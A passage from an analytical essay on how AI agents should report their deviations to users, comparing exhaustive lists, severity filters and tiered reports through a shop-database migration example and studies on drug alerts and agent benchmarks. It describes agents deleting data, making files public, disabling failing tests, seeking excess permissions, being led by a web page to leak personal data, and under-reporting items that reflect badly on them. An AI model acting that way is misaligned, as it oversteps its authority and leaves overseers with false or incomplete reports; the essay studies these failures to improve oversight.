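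Information from outside the agent can help more than further reflection. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiments, telling agents once that verification had failed and giving them one chance to repair the work raised the share of chains they completed from 51% to 59%. *Who Verifies the Tools?* rewrote misleading tool outputs to include the missing facts and instructions on how to treat them. Unsupported claims about search coverage, totals and estimated values fell by between 62 and 92 percentage points, so the agents could take the limits into account once they knew about them.

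### The shop's full list

If the shop's agent follows a strict rule, the owner gets all 40 deviations on Monday. At 20 seconds per item, reading them takes about 13 minutes, which is reasonable for a weekend's work on a system that runs the business. The bigger concern is that the owner may stop paying attention before item 23, the one about the public folder.

An exhaustive list helps least with the folder. Someone needs to deal with the folder before the shop opens, and being able to search for the entry later is worth little once strangers have copied the files. The disabled tests are similar, because a warning about them is most useful on Monday morning.

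The list is much more useful for the time zone (D), the rounding rule and the renamed columns. These cause trouble weeks later, when the accounts don't add up or the accountant's import fails. By then the owner has a specific question and a reason to look for the answer. The agent only had to record the columns' old and new names, without predicting that they would matter.

There could also be a 41st deviation. Suppose the old system's sales query had a condition that skipped canceled orders, and the agent left it out of the new query without realizing what the condition did. Canceled orders now count as sales, but the list doesn't include this change. The agent could have found the error by comparing each month's total in the old and new systems, but only before it deleted the old order table (A). Unless there is a backup, that deletion also removed the best way to find deviations the agent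 doesn't know about.

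## Flagging only irreversible, security-relevant or requirement-breaking changes

An agent can keep its report short by flagging only deviations that are irreversible, affect security, or break a requirement. This rule is appealing because the agent only has to decide whether a deviation falls into one of these three classes, not estimate how much omitting it would harm the user. Each class therefore needs a test that an agent can apply.

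### Can the user get the earlier state back?

Irreversibility is a matter of degree and depends on the cost of undoing an action. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can change course during a task, defines an irreversible action as one for which no compensation exists or compensation is prohibitively expensive. *POLAR* (2026), which describes a way to screen an agent's actions before they run, gives each action a reversibility score.

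Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, use five classes, each with a suggested policy:

| Class | Can the earlier state come back? | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing changed | Act freely |
| Restorable | Yes, exactly, and the agent can do it | Act, then notify |
| Compensable | Nearly, through a further action at a known cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| Hard to recover | Only with human help, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask each time |
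| Irreversible | No | Never act without authorization |

A change counts as exactly reversible only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, the agent can write it back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. For example, an agent can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it can't fully undo putting a file in a public folder once strangers have read it.

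These classes describe what the agent can restore. A report is for the user, so the better test is whether, how easily and until when the user can restore the earlier state. The deleted order table (A) becomes a borderline case if the shop's hosting company keeps backups for seven days. The owner can then recover the table through a support request, but only until the following Saturday. The agent should still flag the deletion and include that date. If it doesn't know of any backup, it should treat the deletion as irreversible, as Waghmare and Sufi's system does by default with actions it doesn't recognize.

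The agent should also call an action an undo only if it reverses the original effects. A message canceling a mistaken notification may limit the damage, but people have still read the notification. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate ordinary software, therefore has the rollback screen mark the effects that the system can't reverse automatically.

### Undo options that expire

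A reversible change can become irreversible within days. If the shop's agent had kept the old order table, the owner could have returned to the old database in 20 minutes on Sunday. By Monday evening, going back would have erased 150 new orders, and re-entering them by hand at two minutes each would have taken five hours.

Waghmare and Sufi reproduced this problem on a small scale. They had an agent's tool edit a file, simulated a later edit by someone else, and then restored the saved original. Restoring it erased the later edit in every test. Merging the two versions preserved the later edit if it was in a separate paragraph, but left the conflict unresolved if both edits were on the same line. In a similar test, deleting a table that the tool had created also deleted a row that someone had added since. The database then matched its original state, so a check that compared only the two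 states would have passed.

Whether an action can be undone also depends on the circumstances. Reopening a closed browser tab restored an unsaved draft in a plain text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Drafts in a richer text editor were lost in all three. An agent therefore can't classify closing a tab as reversible or irreversible without knowing which browser it used, whether the tab held an unsaved draft, and what kind of editor the draft was in.

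Even people who know the classes well may disagree about them. Sufi reviewed 148 of the pair's draft ratings, mostly by approving suggestions from an AI model, and reached the same class in only 75. In 67 of the other 73, the new rating was more severe. Some differences were about whether an outsider might have seen the change and who could reverse it.

### Who can reach data, secrets and systems

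A deviation is security-relevant if it changes who can reach data, secrets (such as passwords and access keys) or systems. The public folder (B) qualifies. So does a case at Anthropic, where someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing and it tried to use a role with full administrative control. The safety classifier in Claude Code blocked the attempt. If the attempt had succeeded, a report that said "billing access is set up" would have been true but would have left out the administrative control.

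The test should also cover changes that make an intruder harder to notice. Disabling logging, for example, doesn't give anyone access, but it may keep the owner from ever learning about a break-in. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes it, along with editing the agent's own permissions, among the blocked actions that weaken a system's defenses.

Uploading code is a borderline case because the same command can be routine if the destination is the team's private repository, or a leak if the destination is public. Anthropic therefore has the classifier check whether the destination is public, private or trusted before the upload runs. An agent needs the same information to decide whether to report an upload.

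Security can also depend on a sequence of harmless-looking steps. Nobody else gained access to the file of staff salaries when the shop's agent opened it, but some of that data could leave the company if the agent later sends a message or opens a web page. The *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave, gives the example of a web page that tells the agent to open an address containing the user's social security number and income. Opening the address would send both to a stranger, even though it looks like the agent is only reading a page.

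Waghmare and Sufi tested a guard that looks for such sequences. Once an agent has read any data, the guard treats every later action that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied it to recorded runs from two benchmarks, including 29 attacks in which they could identify the harmful action. The guard would have stopped all 29 for approval, compared with 18 for a rule that only distinguished reading from writing. All of the improvement came from treating web pages as a possible route for data to leave. In 1,209 harmless runs, the guard would have required approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the simpler rule.

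### Stated and unstated requirements

When the user has stated a requirement, the agent can check each deviation against it. This is easier if the user and agent have agreed on limits in writing. The 2025 *Model Spec* proposes a record of the tools an agent may use, the most it may spend and the time by which it must stop. A program could check the agent's actions against such a record.

Identifying unstated requirements takes judgment. One possible test is to imagine describing the change to the user before the run. If they would almost certainly have said "of course not", the change breaks a requirement. The *Model Spec* mentions a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an agent that deletes all the files. The instruction doesn't forbid this, but hardly anyone would want it. OpenAI's October 2026 update puts more weight on such cases by asking models to understand people's intentions as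 well as their specific instructions. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the update contains a longer discussion of following both the letter and the spirit of an instruction.

The disabled tests (C) show why an agent needs to check both. All the remaining tests pass, but the owner wanted working software, and disabling a failing test defeats that purpose.

Suppose one of the three tests only checked that the shop was running the old version of the database. It can't pass after the move, so disabling it goes against the instruction's wording but arguably serves its purpose. The agent should flag a deviation that goes against either the wording or the purpose, because the owner can dismiss a harmless flag in seconds.

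Anthropic describes a harder case from its incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work on a software project), and the agent tried to delete branches from the shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Deleting them from the server didn't contradict anything the user had said, and some users would have wanted it. When a request is this vague and the action is irreversible, the agent should ask first.

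### How developers use these classes

Anthropic and OpenAI already list irreversible actions and major changes of scope as reasons for an agent to stop and ask. For unattended work, Anthropic also suggests telling the model to go ahead without asking if an action is reversible and follows from the original request. Neither list mentions security, although OpenAI's 2025 *Model Spec* counts expanding permissions as a side effect that the model should minimize.

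Both companies also warn against asking users for approval too often. The *Model Spec* says that frequent requests to confirm trivial actions could teach users to confirm everything automatically, and Anthropic's guide for Claude Fable 5.2 has a section on agents that ask for approvals they don't need. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's October update lets users explicitly override the principle on controlling side effects, which previously had the highest level of authority.

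Anthropic used a finer scale to grade real sessions from May and June 2026. The sessions came from users who had agreed to let the company use their data, and its safety systems had already flagged them. A model gave each session two scores from 0 to 10.

One score measured the severity of the harm. A fully reversible action in the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file, scored 0. Deleting rows from a live business database scored 7, and irreversible, company-wide harm, such as leaking all the source code, scored 10. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A user may have good reasons to delete rows from a live database, and an agent that does so on request hasn't deviated.

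Among flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a harmful action that scored at least 7 for severity and that the user hadn't explicitly requested. The share was 2.4% where the classifier reviewed the actions. These percentages don't describe ordinary sessions, because the sample included only flagged ones. Users also weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

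Deleting the shop's order table would probably score at least 7 for severity. Its score for explicitness is less clear, because "move the database" could include removing the old copy. Disabling the tests would score close to 0 for severity, since the agent can turn them back on with a small edit. A rule based on severity alone would not flag that change, so requirement-breaking changes need their own class.

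### Why a rule for pausing doesn't settle what to report

Many deviations that don't justify pausing the run to ask a question are still worth a line in the report. If the agent reported only the kinds of actions it has to pause for, it would leave out the ones the owner knows least about, which are the reversible actions it took without asking. The owner already knows about the irreversible actions if the agent followed its instructions and asked first. Waghmare and Sufi's policy for restorable changes is "act, then notify", which lets the agent act without asking but requires it to tell the user afterwards.

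Anthropic and OpenAI both suggest separate instructions for reports, such as Anthropic's on skipped steps and OpenAI's on assumptions and decisions. These instructions aren't limited to the three classes, so using the classes to filter a report goes beyond the guidance on pausing and needs its own justification.

### Telling the user in time

If the user first learns of an irreversible action from the report, it is too late for them to decide whether the agent should take it. A well-run agent should therefore have few unapproved irreversible actions to report, because it should have asked about them beforehand or avoided them.

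The agent can often avoid irreversible changes by choosing a different action. In the 2025 *Model Spec*, a user asks for help deleting old promotional emails, and the recommended reply offers to archive them instead so the user can recover them. The shop's agent could similarly rename the old order table and leave the deletion to the owner, who could read Monday's report before deciding.

An agent should flag some deviations immediately instead of waiting for the report. If it has made a folder public, for example, every hour of delay gives strangers more time to find it. Anthropic recommends that developers give long-running agents a tool for messaging the user without stopping work. It adds that Claude Fable 5 rarely uses the tool unless the developer's instructions specify when.

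### Two reservations for Sophia Silva

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, make timing part of a general rule for when an agent may act. They start from presuppositions, the things a request takes for granted. "Cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" presupposes that there is exactly one such reservation. An agent may act only if each claim behind the act meets one of these conditions:

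- The agent has seen that the claim holds, for example because a complete search returned one reservation.
- The user has answered a question about it, for example by saying which reservation to cancel.
- The agent has disclosed the doubt while the user can still undo the act.

Disclosing a guess can justify acting on it, but only if the report arrives while the action can still be undone.

To test whether agents follow the rule, the researchers wrote 16 tasks that involved a permanent action, such as canceling a reservation. They varied what the agent's search tool returned and ran each of 36 earlier models 80 times per condition. They also ran three of the newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, in some conditions. The table shows how often the agents went ahead with the action.

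| Matching records | What the search returned | Earlier models | Newest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The record | 80% | 96–100% |
| Two | One record, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| Two | One record and a note that others may exist | 79% | 3–14% |
| Two | One record and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Two | Both records | 20% | 0% |

Most of the earlier models could report the count correctly when asked, but often acted anyway. The newest models always opened the second record when the tool gave a count, and then never acted. When nothing indicated that a second record existed, they acted about as often as when there was only one.

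No model could have done better in that last situation without asking every time. If an agent's lookups return the same information whether there are one or two reservations, it has no basis for acting less often when there are two. Zhao and colleagues prove this and show that any added instruction to be careful reduces correct actions as much as wrong ones. The remedy is to change the tool so that it reveals the second record or checks for it.

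The researchers also varied what the user said. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete a folder and said it was empty, although its record showed one item. The 27 earlier models that usually acted when such a claim was true acted on a false one 28% of the time on average, compared with 67% when the user made no claim about the contents. The user's claim apparently prompted the models to check it, so stating an assumption may make an agent more careful.

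In one test, a simulated online store included a second customer with the same name and zip code as the person making the request. When the lookup tool returned the wrong customer first, 13 earlier models changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, usually without raising any doubt. Two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. When the tool instead required a street address and checked it, no agent changed the wrong account, and the agents completed about as many tasks as they did without the second customer.

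The least encouraging result for reports comes from a smaller test in which 13 earlier models could undo the action. Models that had held back before now acted more often, but the ability to undo didn't make them more open about it. Of the 12 that acted when the search gave a count, 11 mentioned the other record in at most half of those runs. Qwen3.5-27B had the opposite problem when the action was permanent. In 63% of the runs where it acted on a count, it mentioned the other reservation in its final message, after it had canceled one.

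Zhao and colleagues used short, artificial tasks and a one-sentence description of the agent's role, so the exact rates may differ in real work. They didn't test the newest models on reversible actions, so we don't know whether those models disclose their doubts in time.

The study also shows a gap in the filter. The user requested the cancellation, so the agent deviated only in assuming that it had the right Sophia Silva. An agent that checks only its unrequested actions would miss that assumption. The irreversible class should therefore include any unconfirmed assumption behind an irreversible act, even if the user requested the act.

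### What the shop owner would read

With this filter, the shop's agent reports three of its 40 deviations. It flags the deleted table as irreversible, the public folder as security-relevant and the disabled tests as requirement-breaking. It leaves out the time zone (D) and the rounding rule (E), because the owner can change both back, neither gives anyone access to anything, and the owner said nothing about either.

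In the attention model, this report does much better than the full list but worse than one that also includes D and E. The filter doesn't rank items by value, so the agent reports the disabled tests and omits the time zone, which was worth about twice as much in the euro estimates.

If every change to something the owner took for granted counts as breaking a requirement, the filter will let through most deviations and the list will be long again. The new rounding rule could reasonably count as breaking an unstated requirement, because the owner presumably expected the invoices to keep the same totals. But the owner probably also expected the column names to stay the same and the checkout page to stay as fast, so changes to those would count too.

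The time zone is harder to include even on this reading. Recording orders in the wrong month would break an obvious requirement, but the agent has only guessed the time zone and doesn't know whether the guess is wrong. To catch such guesses, it would have to flag anything that could break a requirement, which again covers a great deal.

### Errors that are reversible only if someone knows

The time zone is easy to correct on Monday. But if the owner files February's tax return on March 10 and doesn't compare the accounts with the bank statements until April, correcting the error will mean amending the return as well as the database. The agent didn't report the error because it was reversible, so the owner didn't know to fix it before it became much harder to reverse.

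This suggests adding a question to the test for irreversibility: would the user discover an unreported change while it is still easy to reverse? For the time zone and the rounding rule, the answer is probably no, so the agent should flag both. A renamed column is different if it makes the accountant's import fail with an error message, because someone will notice and can restore the old name.

The extra question would catch the unnoticed errors that most worry critics of the filter. However, the agent has to predict when people will notice a problem, and many changes go unnoticed because they are harmless. For example, nobody may ever notice that the agent changed the format of a log file. To leave such changes out of its report, the agent has to estimate how much harm they could do, and the filter was supposed to avoid that kind of estimate.

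The filter is even less useful when an agent only gathers information. In the aquarium case, the agent's guess about where the family lived changed nothing in the world and gave nobody access to anything, but it could still have led the family to buy the wrong tickets.

### Small changes that add up to a grave one

An agent that applies the filter to changes one at a time can miss their combined effect. Suppose the owner had required the checkout page to load within two seconds, and the page had loaded in 1.5 seconds before the migration. None of the nine library updates would break this requirement alone, but together they would.

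Later changes can also make an earlier one harder to undo. Reversing one library update may take a minute, but if the agent has since rewritten other code to fit the new version, the owner has to reverse that too. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, someone else had saved a change after the agent's, so the standard command for undoing the latest change removed that person's change from the history and left the agent's in place.

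The agent can reduce this problem by applying the tests to the whole run as well as to each change. It can compare the final state with the original and check whether the difference breaks a requirement, opens access or would be hard to reverse. OpenAI's monitoring system similarly looks at everything an agent has done so far, rather than a single action, for signs that the agent is getting around a user's restriction. The system can pause the session and alert the user.

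### Whether a short list gets read

Defenders of the filter can admit that it misses some things but argue that an owner will read three items and not 40. If every flag is about something serious, the owner also has a reason to keep reading flags in later reports.

The filter doesn't guarantee a short list, though. In Waghmare and Sufi's harmless runs, the guard would have asked for approval for 22% of the agents' actions. At that rate, a session of 59 actions would produce about 13 flags. That estimate is probably too high for coding, because many coding actions only read files or make edits that are easy to reverse, and an action the user requested needs no flag. But an agent that mostly sends messages and makes purchases could produce a long list of serious items.

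The evidence that people pay attention to short lists is also only indirect. Most of Anthropic's 1,053 testers approved a dangerous command even early in a session, and in Yan's experiment people who saw fewer prompts didn't stop more of the agent's overreach. The reply is strongest for deviations that need action on Monday morning, such as the public folder, where being item 1 of 3 instead of item 23 of 40 could matter a lot.

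Flagging only these changes works less well for anything the filter leaves out, because the owner may take three flags to mean the agent changed nothing else important. The agent can make this less likely by adding a sentence that explains the rule and states how many deviations it left out, in this case 37. A curious owner could then ask about them, or the report could have further levels below the flagged items.

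## Sorting deviations into tiers

A tiered report puts the few serious deviations at the top and lists the rest less prominently instead of dropping them. The shop owner could read about the public folder first, find the time zone a few lines down, and look up a renamed column only if an import fails.

### From a log to a report

An agent could build such a report in seven steps:

1. Collect the deviations. The agent writes each one down when it makes it, then compares the final state with the original to find any it failed to write down.
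2. Score each deviation by what the user would lose by not knowing about it, whether they can undo it, and whether they need to do something by a certain date.
3. Assign each deviation to a tier, using a rule that the user or developer chose before the run.
4. Limit the size of the top tier. If it has too many items, the least valuable ones move down.
5. Put the items within each tier in order, with the most valuable or urgent first.
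6. Group the small deviations by what they affect and describe each group in one line. The agent should score the group again, because it may belong in a higher tier than any of its members.
7. Link to the full record, so the user can look up anything the report mentions only briefly.

The first step depends on how accurately the agent describes its own work. Anthropic's guide for Claude Fable 5 suggests telling the model to check each claim in a progress report against a tool result, and to say when it hasn't verified something. In Anthropic's tests, this nearly eliminated made-up status reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them. The check suits claims like "all orders copied", which a tool result can confirm or contradict. It is less likely to uncover the time-zone assumption (D), because the agent may have no tool result about it.

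Developers can also reduce the number of deviations the agent has to sort. The guide for Fable 5.1 includes an instruction for coding tasks to list unrelated problems as possible follow-ups instead of fixing them. Anthropic found that the model made substantially fewer unrequested additions with this instruction, and that its task completion rate did not measurably change.

### How many items belong at the top

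The attention model helps explain the limit in step 4. In a flat list, every extra line makes the owner less likely to take in each of the others. Suppose instead that the owner reads a tiered report from the top, and that their attention to an item depends only on the number of lines from the top of the report to the end of that item's tier.

With the same curve and point values as before, the owner has a 77% chance of taking in each of A, B and C in the top tier, which is worth 231 points. They have a 67% chance of taking in each of D and E in the second tier, which adds 80. One line about the other 35 deviations adds 22 if it conveys all their value. The total is 333 points, compared with 280 for the best flat list.

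| Top tier | Second tier | Value of the report |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | C, D and E | 335 |
| A to C | D and E | 333 |
| A to D | E | 319 |
| A to E | Empty | 302 |

Putting two or three items in the top tier works about equally well here, and each additional item lowers the report's value. Most of the gain over the flat list depends on the assumption that lower tiers take no attention away from the top one. If all six lines compete equally for attention, the report is worth 284 points, hardly more than the flat list.

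### What decides the tier

One scheme from practitioners crosses stakes with reversibility. AI Guild Blue's *Your Agent's Approve Button Is Training Users to Stop Reading* (2026), an article on product design, asks how much is at stake if an action is wrong and whether someone can undo it. The answers determine what the agent does:

| | Reversible | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | Act, log it and offer an easy undo | Let a fixed rule decide |
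| High stakes | Act, then include it in a digest | Ask a person first |

AI Guild Blue's article treats a reviewer's attention as limited, and says an agent wastes it by asking for approval of small, reversible actions. It argues that people review items properly when they read them in a digest at 9:00, but not when the same items interrupt them at 14:12, 14:19 and 14:31. This is plausible, but the article includes no measurements of how well the scheme works.

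Under this scheme, the shop's agent would have asked before deleting the old order table (A). The public folder (B) would go into the digest, because the stakes are high and the owner can make the folder private again in seconds. But if the agent opened the folder on Saturday and the owner reads the digest on Monday, strangers have had two days to copy the files. A good rule must therefore account for how much harm a deviation can do before the owner reads about it.

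Waghmare and Sufi's policy and Anthropic's layout for final reports use different criteria:

| Scheme | What decides the tier | What the tier changes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Guild Blue | Stakes and reversibility | Whether the agent logs the action, follows a rule, adds it to a digest or asks first |
| Waghmare and Sufi | How fully the agent can restore the earlier state | Whether it acts freely, notifies the user, asks first or needs authorization |
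| Anthropic | Whether the agent needs something from the reader | Where the item appears in the report |

An agent can use more than one of these rules because they apply at different times. Before it acts, stakes and reversibility help it decide whether to ask. When it writes the report, the main question is what the owner can still do. If the deleted table survives in a backup that expires on Saturday, the deletion belongs near the top because the owner has a deadline. It can go further down if the owner has already saved a copy.

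### A layout for the final message

Anthropic suggests that after long, unwatched work, Fable 5 should open its message with one sentence on the outcome. Next come the one or two things it needs from the user, each explained as if the user had never heard of it, and then the supporting detail. The agent should write complete sentences, drop any labels it made up while working, and describe each file or setting it mentions in plain language. If the message can't be both short and clear, the agent should make it clear.

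The guide for Fable 5.1 also tells the model to state its assumptions in the summary. If something blocked part of the task, the model should finish the rest and report exactly what it left out and why. It should put ideas for extra work at the end as suggestions.

The Fable 5 guide's layout puts what the agent needs from the user near the top, while the Fable 5.1 guide tells the model that, if a wrong guess would be unsafe or make the work useless, it should put a question at the end of a message that also delivers the work done so far. Putting the question near the top is safer for a reader who starts there and may stop early. In a terminal window, though, only the end of a long message stays on the screen. A developer could test both, or have the agent mention the question in its opening sentence and repeat it at the end.

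Anthropic recommends a messaging tool that shows the user the agent's exact words, not a summary. An agent can use it to report deviations that can't wait for the final message. Anthropic warns against sending routine narration through the same tool, which would defeat its purpose.

The Fable 5 guide gives no data on how well its layout works for readers. The best evidence on whether tiers change what people do comes from hospitals.

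### Drug alerts with and without tiers

When a doctor orders a drug for a hospital patient, the ordering software can check it against the patient's other drugs and warn of a harmful interaction. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic medical centers that used the same service to detect interactions. Only one center's software displayed the alerts differently depending on their severity. The comparison covered 71,350 alerts from February 2004 to February 2005, with 31,876 from the center with tiers and 39,474 from the one without.

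| Alerts that clinicians complied with | With tiers | Without tiers |
|---|---|---|
| All | 29% | 10% |
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |

The 100% figure doesn't measure attention, because the most severe alerts at the center with tiers were hard stops, which blocked the order. *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts* reports a similar figure from another system, where prescribers responded to 100% of 11,350 red alerts because the software required a response, but still regularly overrode some kinds of red alert.

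The moderately severe alerts allow a fairer comparison, because clinicians at both centers could ignore them. Compliance with these alerts was almost three times as high at the center with tiers. A presentation slide titled *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates* gives 11% instead of 10% for the center without tiers, which hardly affects the result. The slide also suggests that compliance was higher with tiers because the system interrupted clinicians less often and so tired them less.

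If that explanation is right, severity labels alone might achieve little. The tiered system combined different displays, hard stops and fewer interruptions, and the study can't separate their effects. The two centers may have differed in their patients, their staff or the rest of their software, and nobody assigned the systems at random. As with the New York reminders, a clinician who dismisses an alert may be right to do so.

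Even without tiers, clinicians complied with 34% of the most severe alerts and 10% of the moderate ones, so they could evidently judge severity to some extent from the content. But they overrode two-thirds of the most severe alerts, which suggests that people can't be relied on to pick out the serious items when everything looks alike.

### Removing the middle tier

Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore instead stopped showing drug interaction alerts of intermediate severity in January 2014, keeping only the severe ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compared the five months before the change with the five months after.

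The share of drug orders that triggered any alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%. To see how clinicians responded to each type of alert, the researchers looked at orders that triggered only one alert. In these orders, clinicians accepted 2.1% of interaction alerts before the change and 3.9% after it. Acceptance of warnings about duplicate drugs stayed at 7.7%, and acceptance of allergy warnings fell from 21.4% to 17.9%, although the hospital had also hoped that people would pay more attention to these other types of alert.

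Even the small improvement in the acceptance rate may not mean that clinicians paid closer attention. The earlier rate covers intermediate and severe alerts, while the later one covers only severe alerts, which clinicians may always have accepted more often. The number of accepted interaction alerts also fell, from 398 to 175. If most of those acceptances were sound, the hospital raised its acceptance rate but lost more than half of the useful responses.

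This hospital's drug database graded interactions by severity, but its software used the grades only to determine whether an alert appeared. Intermediate and severe alerts had the same window, font and color. The study therefore tested a shorter list rather than a tiered one, and the shorter list still got little attention. Paterno and colleagues found a much larger difference where the software treated the tiers differently. The hospitals, years and software differ, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it is a reason for an agent to give each tier its own place or timing as well as its own label.

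It isn't clear how many tiers are best. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* found no consensus in medicine on the number of severity levels or their names. One proposed classification has five, while the US Veterans Administration uses two, "critical" and "significant". An agent can merge two tiers in its report if the user would treat them the same way.

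### When developers want an overview

The hospital alerts interrupted people in the middle of their work. In *Rasoi*, Sahni, Zhang and colleagues (November 2026) studied when developers want to review an agent's changes. They gave 12 developers a tool to use for a week on their own projects. After an agent edits a program, the tool draws a map of the program's structure and marks what the agent added, changed or removed. The map opens with an overview of the system and the outside services it uses, and developers can move down through its main parts to individual components.

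Eight of the 12 agreed that Rasoi was most useful at specific moments rather than throughout their work. They mainly opened it after a large change, a failed bug fix, or a series of edits that left them unsure of the state of the code. A closing report arrives at a similar moment, when the user has to decide whether to accept the work.

In two cases, the overview was enough to reveal a problem. One developer had asked an agent to make an Android accessibility app "more robust". A "-1" in the summary of changes led the developer to discover that the agent had removed a sound that warned users. Another developer had asked an agent to split a website's code into modules, but the map showed no new parts. This made the developer suspicious before running the code, and the agent's changes had broken it.

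Both problems showed up because Rasoi compares two versions of the code instead of relying on the agent's description of its work. An agent's report could likewise open with a few counts from such a comparison. In the shop's case, a reader who saw "397 of 400 tests ran" would know that three had not run, even if the agent forgot to mention it.

Developers also wanted particular details. A physicist wanted to trace how one change would affect later calculations of a magnetic field. An engineer moving an app between database services wanted to see which functions still used the old one. Similarly, the shop owner's accountant would find a record that can be searched for "invoice totals" more useful than one sorted by file name.

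Ten participants said Rasoi made them more confident in their own understanding of the code, but only two said it made them trust the agent more. Sahni and colleagues consider this a good result, since such a tool is meant to help people judge the work for themselves. But participants rated themselves, and the study didn't compare Rasoi with another tool or measure whether the extra confidence was justified. In the earlier Microsoft experiment, lists of requirements and assumptions made people more confident in wrong answers too.

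### The shop owner's report

A tiered report on the database migration could look like this:

> The order database now runs on the new version, and all tests pass except three that I switched off. Before you open today, the "uploads" folder needs to be closed, because I made it public and anyone can read it. You also need to secure a backup of the old order table, because I deleted the original, and have someone fix the faults behind those three tests. This week, I need to know whether the old system used Berlin time. I assumed UTC, so some February orders may appear in March. You also need to decide this week whether checkout can be 0.7 seconds slower after nine library updates, and check the new rounding rule, because totals may not match your invoices. The other 26 changes are small, but renamed columns may break outside programs that read the order table. The full list is in DECISIONS.md.

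This report uses deadlines to separate the tiers. The time zone (D) and the rounding rule (E) go in the second tier because they do no harm this morning, but the owner should settle them before filing a tax return or closing the month's accounts. Listing them only in the record isn't enough, because neither produces an error message that would prompt the owner to look there.

D comes first in its tier because it is worth the most and because the owner may be the only one who knows the answer. E is worth about a tenth as much as D in the original euro estimates, and the best flat list left it out. A tiered report can include E near the bottom, where it should distract less from the other items than it would in a flat list.

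The disabled tests (C) come first, although they were worth only €360 in those estimates and D was worth €750, because a warning about the tests loses much of its value once the shop is open. Suppose the owner has a 10% chance of stopping after each item. Listing D fourth instead of third then costs about €32 on average, before counting the benefit of a timely warning about the tests. If the heading "This week" makes half of readers stop there, the cost rises to about €158. In that case the agent could move D up or mention the accounts in its opening sentence.

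The library updates get their own line in the second tier because the agent scored them as a group. The renamed columns stay in the last paragraph, where the owner can recognize a problem that the agent can't assess.

The first item could be better still. If the agent can close the folder without breaking anything, it should do so and report how long the folder was public. The owner would then only have to decide whether to look into who had opened the files.

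### When everything moves to the top

The top tier is likely to get crowded if users complain more about omissions than about length. Each item moved up seems harmless, but the top tier gradually becomes the full list.

Hospitals have tried regrading alerts as a remedy. In *Reduction of clinical support warnings through recategorization of severity levels*, Parke, Santiago and colleagues (2015) had an expert panel review a medical center's drug-interaction alerts over three months. The panel lowered the severity of 99 of the 201 most frequent alerts. Parke and colleagues concluded that regrading can reduce unimportant alerts and, with them, alert fatigue. The study compared a single center before and after the change, so other changes there may have affected the result.

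A developer could do something similar every few months by looking at which kinds of top-tier items users acted on. Kinds that nobody acted on could move to a lower tier, unless they warn of something rare and serious.

A fixed limit is simpler, and in the closest test of one, by Zhang and colleagues, agents lost little by asking simulated users fewer questions. But a run can produce five urgent problems. The agent should then say at the top that there are five and list the most urgent first, so that the limit doesn't hide any.

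### When nobody opens the lower tiers

Users may read only the top tier and ignore the rest, including the link to the record. If so, the effect is the same as if the agent had flagged only serious changes.

The agent can make the lower tiers more useful by describing consequences instead of categories. An owner has no reason to open a list labeled "26 minor changes", but can see from "Renamed columns may break outside programs" when they might need it. Rasoi offers some support for this, since the "-1" prompted a developer to look for the missing feature. But the participants had agreed to use the tool and answer questions about it every day, so they were probably more curious than most users.

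Another remedy is to show an item again when it becomes relevant. If the owner asks the agent in March to prepare February's accounts, the agent can start by asking about the time zone. Bui and Evangelopoulos propose a similar approach, in which the agent waits until the developer turns to the checkout code, but they haven't tested it with users. Reminding the owner this way requires the agent to keep its record between runs and to recognize that the new task depends on the old assumption.

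### When a short top tier looks like a clean result

Readers may take a short or empty top tier, like a short list of grave flags, to mean that nothing else is wrong, when it only means that the agent found nothing else it considered urgent.

To avoid this, the agent can state what it did and didn't check: "Nothing needs your attention today. I compared the order totals in both databases, but I couldn't test the accountant's import." The owner can act on the second sentence, whereas a general warning that the agent can make mistakes would soon become familiar and easy to skip.

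Anthropic's instruction to state what the model hasn't verified would produce sentences of this kind. Its tests showed fewer made-up claims, but they don't establish whether readers become appropriately cautious. The Microsoft experiment measured misplaced confidence but didn't vary whether the report described gaps in its checks. A researcher could add such a sentence to half of the reports in a similar experiment and compare how often people accept wrong answers.

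### When borderline items move down

A limit on the top tier can also lead the agent to rank a deviation too low. When the tier is full, the agent has to move something down, and it may choose an item that reflects badly on its work, such as the disabled tests.

To handle close cases, the agent can score every deviation before it counts how many fit in the top tier. It can then move an item up if its score is close to the threshold, and record the reason whenever the limit forces an item down. Someone can later compare a sample of these decisions with what the user would have wanted.

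How easily a deviation can be fixed can also break a tie. One expert quoted in the work on criteria for drug alerts argued that an interaction should count as more severe if the doctor has an easy alternative, because there is less reason to accept the risk. Similarly, an agent could move a deviation to a higher tier if the owner can fix it in a minute, as with the public folder.

The hospital comparison by Paterno and colleagues doesn't test these rules, because it took the severity grades as given. Readers may not agree with the grades. The Johns Hopkins study cites research that found no correlation between an alert's official severity and how many clinicians thought the hospital could safely turn it off. A shop owner may likewise care more about a slower checkout than about a disabled test, so the agent needs to learn from the owner's corrections as well as follow the rule.

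## Who decides what is left out

Whatever the reporting rule, the agent that did the work usually applies it. It decides which tier the disabled tests belong in and whether the public folder is security-relevant. Even an agent that has to list everything decides which of its choices count as deviations.

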